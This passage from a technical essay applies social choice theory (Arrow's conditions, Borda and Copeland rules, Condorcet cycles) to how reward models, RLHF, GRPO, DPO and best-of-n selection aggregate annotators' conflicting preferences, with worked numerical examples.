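The confusion matters because the two conditions need different defences. Independence keeps a decision from depending on opinions about options that nobody can choose, and it spares the group from collecting those opinions. Defending contraction consistency requires a reason why the choice from one menu should constrain the choice from another. In the seven-voter case, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so any rule that follows the majority on pairs and picks something from the full menu must break contraction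 consistency.

### Aggregating choices instead of rankings

Kretz and Puppe (2025) let individuals, too, submit choice functions instead of rankings, so each person says which options they would accept from each menu. The rule must respect unanimity, and additional support must never hurt an option. Under a strong form of independence, whether the group accepts x from a menu depends only on which individuals accept x from that menu. The group's choices must also satisfy the same consistency condition as the individuals' choices.

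Their first theorem covers choices that come from an acyclic pairwise relation, meaning those that satisfy contraction and expansion consistency. Only dictatorship meets the theorem's conditions, and the same is true if the relation must be quasi-transitive or a full ordering. The stronger independence condition rules out Gibbard's oligarchies.

The second theorem drops contraction consistency and keeps expansion consistency. If there are at least four options, one person still dictates the choice from every menu except the one containing all the options. From that menu, the group must accept everything this person accepts, but may accept others too.

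Under path independence, their third theorem allows oligarchies, in which the group accepts whatever at least one oligarch accepts. If everyone is an oligarch, the group rejects an option only when nobody would choose it. Two people with opposite rankings of three options then choose like the diner with two moods. When all three options are available, they reject the middle one because it is nobody's favourite.

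The last theorem assumes no consistency between menus, only that the group always accepts at least one option. If the rule also treats people equally, and treats the options on any one menu equally, it must accept an option exactly when enough people do. With 100 people and three options, the required number can be at most 34, because if it were 35, a split of 34, 33 and 33 would leave no option accepted. In large groups, the highest share of people the rule can require approaches one divided by the number of options on the menu.

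Such quota rules avoid dictators and vetoes in the usual sense by accepting many options. Requiring contraction consistency makes them accept even more, because any number of supporters that is enough on the largest menu must then be enough on every smaller one. With 16 options and 1,000 people, an answer with 63 supporters would have to remain acceptable against a single rival that the other 937 prefer. A developer who has to show one answer would need another rule to choose among those accepted.

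The relevance of these theorems to Arrow's problem depends on the independence condition, and Kretz and Puppe call theirs "undoubtedly strong". Arrow's version lets the group use each person's whole ranking of the menu. Under theirs, whether the group accepts an option can depend only on which people would accept that option. Suppose three annotators submit their original rankings, which form the Condorcet cycle, and the group accepts every answer that beats each of the others directly or through a chain of majority wins. The group then accepts all three answers. If annotator 2 changes from b, c, a to b, a, c, answer a beats both of the others and the group accepts only a. Each annotator's first choice is the same, so Kretz and Puppe's condition forbids this change in the group's choice. Arrow's condition allows the change, which seems sensible.

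With an odd number of people and strict rankings, this chain rule satisfies expansion consistency as well as Arrow independence, and it has no dictator. The near-dictatorship in the second theorem is therefore a result of the stronger independence condition, and it does not show that expansion consistency is dangerous in Arrow's own setting. (The rule has a fault of its own. From the menu with the clumsy draft d it accepts all four answers, including d, which everyone thinks worse than c.)

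Kretz and Puppe also consider an intermediate condition, under which the group's choice from a menu may depend on everything each person accepts from that menu. Approval voting, which selects the options that most people accept, meets this condition but still breaks contraction consistency. Suppose three people rank the options x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, y, x, and each accepts only their favourite from each menu. All three options tie on the full menu, but y beats x by two to one when z is removed.

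A 2005 theorem by the mathematician Saharon Shelah suggests that insisting on a single winner does not avoid the impossibility. In the theorem, each person chooses exactly one option from each menu, and these choices need not fit a ranking or satisfy contraction consistency. They need only follow a shared pattern that rules out some possible behaviour and still holds when the options swap names. Under conditions like Arrow's, only a dictatorship guarantees that the group's choices will follow the same pattern. If the pattern ruled nothing out, a plurality vote on each menu with a fixed tie-breaking rule would meet the conditions without a dictator. Kretz and Puppe note that the theorem depends crucially on single-valued choice. It also depends on requiring the group to behave like its members, a demand that Buchanan rejected.

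Sen derived a different impossibility in 1993 without requiring the group's choices to be consistent in any way. He assumed that certain groups of people can block an option whenever a particular rival is available, whatever else is on the menu. Kretz and Puppe fairly object that this power brings back the kind of link between menus that he meant to avoid.

### Other ways out

Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking of the options. Arrow excluded strength of preference because, he wrote, "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Sen extended the framework to include comparisons of utility between people. Suppose the three annotators rate answers a, b and c on a common scale: 10, 9 and 0 for the first annotator, 0, 10 and 2 for the second, and 5, 4 and 6 for the third. Their rankings still form a Condorcet cycle, but the totals of 15, 23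 and 8 put b first, a second and c last. The comparison between any two answers depends only on the ratings of those two. But the totals are meaningful only if a point from one annotator is worth as much as a point from another. The third annotator's ratings may be close together because that annotator cares less about the question, or just dislikes extreme ratings.

People's preferences may also have more structure than Arrow assumed. Duncan Black found that majority cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. The three answers could run from mildest to toughest, from patience to conversation to the letter. Annotator 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because they rank the letter first, patience second and conversation last. If they preferred conversation to patience, majorities would rank the answers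 a, b, c without a cycle. Buchanan adds that the guarantee fails once options differ in more than one respect, and answers to most questions differ in many.

The philosophers Wesley Holliday and Mikayla Kelley propose relaxing both independence and transitivity. In their advantage-standard model, the group strictly prefers x to y when x's advantage over y exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how people compare x with y, while the standard may depend on their full rankings. For instance, the advantage can be the majority margin, and the standard for a pair in a cycle can be the smallest margin in that cycle. Among the seven voters above, x leads y by one vote, while y leads z and z leads x by three votes each. The standard is therefore one vote, so x's lead over y doesn't count but the other two leads do, and y is the only undefeated option.

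Opinions about z can thus cancel the group's preference for x over y but never reverse it. Holliday and Kelley show that weakening both conditions in this way avoids the impossibility theorems that apply to weakening only one. The resulting group preference is still not an ordering, since the group prefers y to z and z to x but not y to x. It also doesn't settle what to do when the menu changes. With z on the menu, x and y count as tied, but if the group recomputes the standard for {x, y} alone, x wins by four votes to three.

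A group can also choose at random with carefully set probabilities, as a maximal lottery does, instead of naming a winner.

### One menu and many menus

Much of the difficulty goes away if the group will only face one menu of options. Contraction consistency, expansion consistency and path independence all relate choices from different menus, so they impose no constraint here. Arrow independence is satisfied automatically, because there are no options outside the menu to ignore. The group can use the Borda count, ranked pairs or instant runoff, none of which has a dictator.

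An impossibility result for such a group needs a stronger independence condition that applies within the menu. One version says that if x wins, and nobody then changes their mind about x and y, y must not become the winner. With three or more options and unrestricted preferences, any rule that always returns exactly one winner, respects unanimity and has no dictator violates this condition for some preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting is a close relative. In the seven-voter example, the Borda count first chooses y, then switches to x when three voters swap z and x below their favourite, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The swap raised x in three people's rankings, and a group could reasonably count that in x's favour. Giving up this condition is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a dictator.

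Best-of-n seems to choose from a new menu of answers each time, and most of these menus are unrelated. Answers about a noisy neighbour and answers about a tax form never appear together, so no consistency condition links the two choices. The conditions matter only when the same answers appear on more than one menu, such as when a developer samples more responses to a prompt, filters some out, or splits them into batches.

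Under the Borda count, the three original answers tie with three points each. If the system then samples d, the clumsy version of c, the scores become four for a, five for b, six for c and three for d. Now c wins outright, although no annotator has changed their mind about a, b or c, and nobody thinks d is better than c. A developer can treat this as a harmless way to break a tie. If the developer instead rules it out by requiring path independence, along with weak Pareto and Arrow independence, some annotators will hold vetoes.

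## What do training and best-of-n selection take from a reward model's scores?

A reward model scores each response to a prompt separately, so adding the clumsy draft d to a batch does not change the scores of a, b and c. Choosing the highest-scoring response therefore gives consistent choices across batches, and those choices amount to a ranking. Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of the scores, while others also depend on the sizes of the gaps between them. For now, we assume that the developer already has the scores, however the annotators' disagreements shaped them.

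### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here r(y) is a response's score, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and the second sum is the KL divergence written out in full. To find the optimum, define the policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the score gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

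β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this penalised objective as the core of RLHF, DPO and several other methods.

The formula multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first response's score minus the second's. Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c equal probability and β is 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the optimal probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, they are about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. The ranking is the same, but b's probability nearly doubles. A developer who knew only the ranking could not work out which policy to aim for, because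 the optimal policy balances the reward gained by shifting probability against the penalty for shifting it, and the ranking does not show how large that gain is.

Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the optimal probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the scores by 10, to 20, 10 and 0, would put more than 99.99% of the probability on a. Multiplying β by 10 as well would restore the original probabilities, so the gaps between scores matter only relative to β.

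As the penalty weight β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state this as a theorem about "preference collapse", in which the policy no longer reflects minority preferences. So for one prompt with no penalty, training needs only the top response. But a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. Maximizing average reward means weighing the gain against the loss, which again requires the sizes of the gaps between scores.

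### Which changes to a reward are harmless?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave the result of each use the same. They also worked out which changes leave each kind of data the same. Data are sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same.

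Their theorems cover tasks with many successive decisions, and a prompt with one response is the simplest case. In that case, the set of optimal policies stays the same under any change to the scores that keeps the same top-scoring responses. They also studied policies that choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The penalised optimum has this form when the reference model is uniform. In the one-response case, such a policy stays the same for a prompt only if the change adds the same constant to every score for that prompt.

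Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. An annotator who always picks the higher-scoring response reveals only the order of the scores. An annotator who makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 52% of the time when they differ by 0.1. With enough comparisons, we can use these frequencies to estimate how far apart the scores are.

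The relative sizes of the differences between scores depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response C 73% of the time, and response B to C 99% of the time. B's lead over C is 4.6 times A's under the Bradley-Terry model, but 3.8 times A's if the noise follows a normal distribution. Both models fit the same data and give the same ranking, but penalised training would produce different policies from their scores.

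*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a developer needs to learn the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order of the scores. On this view, a classifier that predicts which of two responses is better would do as well as a Bradley-Terry model. The claim is correct for picking the best of several samples but wrong for penalised training, where scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 lead to a different policy than scores of 2, 1 and 0, even though the order is the same.

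The gaps between scores also affect training speed. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), RLHF is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to most of the responses a policy produces, however accurately it ranks them. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 rank a, b and c correctly, but moving probability from c to a barely raises the average reward. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one with larger gaps. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen the gaps in this example, but no single multiplier helps if the model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

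### Group-relative training and DPO

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, rescales the scores for each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

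If the group consists of a, b and c with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, they are 0.76, 0.65 and −1.41. The ranking is the same in both cases, but response b gets no push in the first and a strong upward push in the second, so GRPO also depends on more than a ranking. However, it uses only the relative sizes of the gaps, since scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give the same results as 2, 1 and 0. This rescaling helps on prompts where the reward model barely separates the responses, but it also magnifies differences that may be noise. Some later versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the absolute sizes of the gaps matter again.

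When a group has two responses, GRPO's normalized scores are always 1 and −1 unless the original scores tie, so only the order of the scores matters. The size of the gap between scores also doesn't matter when a program marks each answer right or wrong, because any two numbers give the same normalized scores as long as the number for "right" is higher.

DPO needs gaps too, because it applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to the scores that the policy implies. Between a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, the implied gap is

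β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

If annotators choose a over b 73% of the time, a policy that fits this frequency has an implied reward gap of about 1. The policy raises the odds of a over b by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

If every recorded comparison favours a, no finite gap fits best, because the penalty keeps falling as a's lead grows. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, identity preference optimisation, whose squared penalty is smallest when the implied gap equals 1. The method determines the size of the gap here, because the data contain only an order.

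### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selects the sampled response with the highest score, so it depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the system draws two responses from a, b and c with replacement, and all nine ordered pairs are equally likely. Response a is selected in the five pairs that contain it, b in three, and c only when both draws are c. The selection probabilities are therefore 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, whether a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0 or 2, 1.9 and 0.

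Beirami and colleagues give the general formula for responses without tied scores. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws scores above y, and the second is the probability that they all score below it. The formula uses the reference probabilities and the order of the outputs, but not their scores.

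Best-of-n needs only a winner from each batch, but its overall behaviour depends on the entire ranking. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses and the system samples 16. The best response appears in only 1.6% of batches. In 85% of batches, none of the ten best responses appears, so the winner depends on how the remaining responses are ranked. The bottom of the ranking matters much less, because a response from the bottom half wins only if all 16 draws come from that half, which happens once in 65,536 batches.

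*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for a continuous range of scores. If u is the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response, then with n samples the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With 64 samples, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same density and also analyses Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of samples is random. This variant also depends only on the order of the scores.

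For n of at least 2, best-of-n raises a response's probability by a larger factor the higher the response ranks, so an observer who knew both distributions could recover the complete ranking. The logarithms of these factors also work as scores. In the best-of-2 example the factors are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, and their logarithms are 0.51, 0 and −1.10. Penalised training with those scores and a β of 1 would produce exactly the best-of-2 probabilities. Best-of-n is thus equivalent to penalised training with one particular set of gaps, which come from the ranking and the reference model instead of the reward model. (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that a reward fitted to the choices themselves can preserve the ranking in a similar way.)

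*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-n and KL-constrained training become almost the same as responses grow longer and n grows exponentially with their length. This result helps explain why the two methods can perform alike. But the gaps between scores can still matter at the values of n and β that developers use, as the three-response example shows.

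### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Sampling many responses for every user takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes train the model to produce the highest-scoring responses directly. Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, was further trained on best-of-n outputs. In the simplest version, the developer samples n responses to each training prompt, keeps the best, and trains the model to make those responses more probable. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the new policy would have the best-of-n distribution. Methods that distil best-of-n into a model also aim at this distribution, so they too need only the order of the responses to each prompt.

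Repeating the procedure strengthens the selection. If the policy already matches best-of-2 and the developer applies best-of-2 again with the same reward model, the result matches best-of-4. In the three-response example, this raises a's probability from 0.56 to 0.80.

The order of responses to each prompt is not enough if the developer keeps only responses that score above a fixed threshold. The same threshold applies to every prompt, but adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. The threshold could therefore be strict for one prompt and lenient for another, even if the responses to both are equally good.

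The table compares these uses for a single prompt, assuming that the policy can take any form.

| Use of the scores | Changes to the scores that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Maximising average reward without a penalty | Any that keep the same responses on top |
| Best-of-n, or training a model to imitate it | Any that preserve the order |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
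| Maximising average reward with a penalty | Adding a constant |

### Errors in size and errors in order

Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which limits the damage from a single inflated score. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10 and every other response 0. With a β of 1, the penalised optimum returns the bad response about 96% of the time. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, and would do so even if the mistaken score were 100. Best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n.

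Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for 16 samples. Earlier papers treated this bound as the exact value. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69, for any n.

Ranking errors can still do serious harm, especially among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of responses are bad. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of them, so the reward model could order 98% of pairs correctly. Yet best-of-64 would return a bad response 47% of the time. This chance rises with n, a problem Gui and colleagues call inference-time reward hacking. They prove that increasing n can reduce average quality only if true quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

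Rare errors can cause such a fall. Gui and colleagues show that larger samples keep helping if random errors are independent of true quality and follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are likely enough, as under a Student's t distribution, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-n does no better than a random draw. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers and finds that reward hacking can occur even with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

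Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models on public data with 32 responses per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation. The researchers also found a failure in mathematics when they showed a reward model named Tulu the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256. When they replaced the missing question with a placeholder, the drop was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the failure came partly from the unusual input format, not from missing information alone.

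How serious such errors are depends on how a developer measures success. Audrey Huang and colleagues had judged reward models by their average squared error and policies by their average true reward, and had concluded that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that multiplying the scores by a constant changes the squared error but not what best-of-n selects. They measure a reward model by how often it orders two typical responses correctly, and a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the reference model. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. (Beirami and colleagues put a ceiling of n/(n + 1) on this win rate, or about 94% for 16 samples.)

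The two results do not contradict each other. Sriraman and Block's measure suits cases where the only evidence is which response people prefer. It is less suitable when some bad answers are far worse than others, because it treats confusing a good answer with a slightly better one as equal to confusing a good answer with a dangerous one. Sriraman and Block accept that ordering pairs accurately does not guarantee a high average true reward. A developer who cares about the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one needs to know how much worse the dangerous one is, and the order cannot provide that.

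When a task has only right and wrong answers, the selector doesn't need a full ranking. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study selectors that succeed if they return any acceptable response. If each sampled response has at least a 20% chance of being acceptable, their bound guarantees that 24 samples will include an acceptable one with 99% probability. The selector then has to tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't have to rank the acceptable ones.

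### Combining several people's scores

All of these uses start from one score per response. If the system instead predicts a separate score for each person, it must combine those scores before it can choose a response, and choosing even a single winner may require more information than each person's ranking provides.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system of this kind. Small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, then drafted 16 statements intended to win the group's agreement. A reward model predicted how far each person would agree with each statement, and the system chose the statement with the best combined score. Its formula for n people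 with predicted scores u₁ to uₙ was

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where α measures aversion to inequality. An α of zero gives the mean. As α approaches 1 the formula approaches the nth root of the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. Bakker and colleagues call this a social welfare function, using the phrase for a formula that combines utilities and not for Arrow's kind of rule.

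The three versions can disagree. Suppose the system predicts these scores for statements J, K and L:

- J: 9, 8 and 1
- K: 7, 7 and 3
- L: 5, 5 and 4

J has the highest mean, K the highest product and L the highest minimum. The next table shows what happens if the third person's scores all rise by 5 or all triple. Neither change affects that person's ranking of the statements.

| Rule | Original scores | Third person's scores plus 5 | Third person's scores times 3 |
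|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | J | J | K |
| Product | K | J | K |
| Minimum | L | K | K |

The mean, like a total, needs a common unit but not a common starting point. The product needs positive scores and a meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit. The minimum needs a shared scale on which one person's 4 can count as higher than another's 3. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were "cardinal and comparable", meaning that gaps have meaningful sizes and scores can be compared between people.

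Their training data only weakly support this assumption. Each participant rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons between pairs of statements, dropped ties, and trained the reward model to predict which statement in each pair the participant preferred. Adding a constant to all of the model's scores for one person on a question would not change these predictions. The model still assigns each person an overall level of agreement, but the comparisons cannot show whether that level is right. The level can affect which statement is chosen by product or minimum, but not by mean.

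In their human test, participants agreed more with statements that the system chose by the mean than with single unselected drafts from the same fine-tuned model. On questions that had divided a group, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds with selection and 31.9% without it.

The researchers then compared the three rules in a separate human experiment. No rule showed the expected advantage on its own measure. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the mean won more agreement from each group's least satisfied member than those chosen by the minimum, the rule meant to favor that member.

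Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raised the lowest ratings, leaving little for the other rules to improve. Alternatively, errors in the predicted levels may have caused the minimum to identify the wrong person as least satisfied. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so its null result is not evidence that comparability between people is unimportant.

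## What ranking does a reward model produce when annotators disagree?

A reward model fits scores to annotators' comparisons, and these scores rank the responses even when the comparisons conflict. The ranking depends on which pairs the annotators compared and which scores the model can produce.

### Score differences around a cycle

If a share p of annotators prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula matches that share only when the difference in scores equals log[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds. A two-thirds majority has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69. In the noisy-neighbour case, an exact fit would need a to lead b by 0.69, b to lead c by 0.69 and c to lead a by 0.69. But for any scores at all,

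[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0.

The three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong and colleagues use this sum as a test. If the log-odds around some loop of responses do not add up to zero, no scores can match all the frequencies.

The sum can differ from zero even without a cycle. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer a to c. These majorities rank a first, b second and c third. Matching the first two majorities takes a score lead of 0.69 for each, which puts a ahead of c by 1.39 and predicts that 80% of annotators prefer a to c, when only 67% do. Scores can still get the direction of every majority right here. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority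 if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

Such scores exist, but training may not find them. The scores with the lowest total penalty can contradict a majority preference even when the majority preferences form a perfect ranking.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the share of annotators who prefer a response to another, averaged over all the other responses. Their result assumes that the developer samples all pairs of responses equally often, has unlimited data, and can give each response any score.

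The reason lies in the condition for the lowest penalty. Raising a response's score reduces the penalty on the comparisons it won and increases the penalty on those it lost. At the minimum these two effects cancel for every response y, which gives

Σ P(y ≻ y′) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

Both sums run over the other responses y′. P(y ≻ y′) is the share of annotators who prefer y to y′, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted share. So the model must get each response's total wins right, though it may get every individual pair wrong. If y has a higher score than z, its predicted share is higher against every third response and above one half against z itself. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total, which is its Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise a response that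 wins every comparison would need an infinite score. The order stays the same.)

The three noisy-neighbour answers have equal totals, so the fit gives them the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Penalised training on those scores would not change the answers' relative probabilities.

Even when the majorities form a ranking, the reward model can put a different option first, as an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Red gets seven Borda points, blue six and green two, so the reward model ranks red first. Solving the equations above gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

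| Comparison | Share of the group | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The predicted totals for each colour are correct. For instance, red's wins add up to 140% in both columns. But the scores predict that a majority prefers red to blue, when the majority actually prefers blue. This happens because the vote for red over green is unanimous, and the fit can only get closer to 100% on that pair by raising red's score or lowering green's.

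The outcome is easy to defend because nobody ranks red last and two of the five rank blue last, although *Jackpot!* calls it counterintuitive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count's preference for broadly acceptable options may explain why some trained models seem to give a "safe average" answer. This is plausible, but other parts of training also encourage such answers, and the Borda result alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

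Disagreement can also have sources other than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not given to the reward model. For example, Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset contains comparisons that annotators made under two different instructions. A reward model trained on the combined data treats the two instructions much as it would two groups of voters.

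### Which pairs the annotators see

If a developer samples some pairs more often than others, each term in the balance condition gets a weight, and the scores may no longer follow the ordinary Borda count. Suppose nobody compares c with a in the noisy-neighbour case. The reward model then fits the other two majorities exactly by scoring a 0.69 above b and b 0.69 above c. It predicts that 80% of annotators prefer a to c, although two thirds prefer c to a. Leaving out b against c would put c first, and leaving out a against b would put b first. The choice of pairs can therefore determine which answer comes first, as the order of comparisons can in a knockout.

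The ranking can change even when annotators compare every pair. If they compare a with b twice as often as each of the other pairs, the three-way tie breaks into the order a, c, b, with a about 0.27 ahead of b, even though their opinions haven't changed.

The language model often supplies the responses, so those it writes more often appear in more pairs. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the language model, the fitted reward model ranks responses by how often they beat a random draw from the language model. Suppose the language model writes b half the time and a and c a quarter of the time each. Then a wins 54% of its comparisons (counting a comparison with itself as half a win), b wins 50% and c wins 46%. Response a ranks first because it beats b, the most frequent response.

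Near-copies have a similar effect. Adding the clumsy draft d moved c to the top of the Borda count, and a reward model fitted evenly to all four drafts would also rank c first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry penalty can make the result robust to near-copies.

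### When scores depend on features

In practice, a reward model's architecture limits the scores it can assign. A neural network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer computes the score from that list. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case where the embedding is fixed and the score is a weighted sum of its numbers. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these numbers, using their own weights.

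Ge and colleagues ask for two properties. Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to scores, requires the scores to respect every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one and some weighted sum can produce it. The Borda count already violates the majority condition in the colours example, though it satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that with weighted sums the usual fit can violate both. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry penalty and essentially every other convex penalty that a developer might use.

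A version of their construction with round numbers shows how a reward model can contradict a preference that every annotator shares. Each response is described by two features, detail and politeness. Two thirds of the annotators value the two features equally, while the other third dislike detail and don't care about politeness.

- U has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness.
- V has 1 unit of each.
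- W has none of either.

The majority ranks them U, V, W and the minority ranks them W, V, U, so every pair splits two to one. The best-fitting scores for U, V and W are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A weight of 0.47 on detail and zero on politeness gives exactly these scores, so politeness has no effect on them.

We now add a near-copy of each response. Each copy has 0.01 less detail than its original, and the copy of W also has 0.02 more politeness. Everyone prefers the copy of W to W, the majority because it gains more politeness than it loses detail and the minority because it has less detail. But the fitted weights barely move from 0.47 for detail and zero for politeness, so the copy scores below W.

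The fitted model leaves W and its copy in the wrong order because correcting it would barely improve the fit. The two are so similar that their scores must be close in either order, and giving politeness enough weight to reverse them would worsen the fit on the many pairs that differ more. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the situation to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators keeps the weights from growing, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features have the most influence on how the weights are set.

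The harm in this example is tiny because the two responses are nearly identical. The theorem shows that standard training can produce a reward model that scores a response higher even though every annotator considers it worse, but it doesn't show how often real reward models do this.

### A rule with guarantees, and richer reward models

Ge and colleagues first try counting only the majority's verdict on each pair. This restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They prove that any rule that uses only these majority verdicts and must return a weighted sum violates Pareto optimality for some set of annotators.

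Their alternative starts from the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats in majority comparisons. The rule works as follows:

1. Discard every ranking that no weighted sum can produce, and every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that can still come first, put the one with the highest Copeland score there.
3. Fill the second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

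The rule is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. At least one ranking always passes the first step, because every annotator's own ranking does. The rule satisfies both properties. It also ranks first any response that most annotators rank first, and a winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. A computer can find the result in a reasonable time by solving a small linear program for each response it tries in each position.

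To apply the rule, a developer would have to estimate from a sample the majority preference and any unanimous preference for every pair. The rule also determines only the order, which is enough for best-of-n selection but not for penalised training.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible does not by itself remove the problem. Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on the size of its parameters. Their proof fixes the reward model first, then builds a set of responses large enough to exceed its flexibility. For polynomials of degree d, it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. This particular construction would not apply to a developer who had a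 fixed set of responses and could keep enlarging the model.

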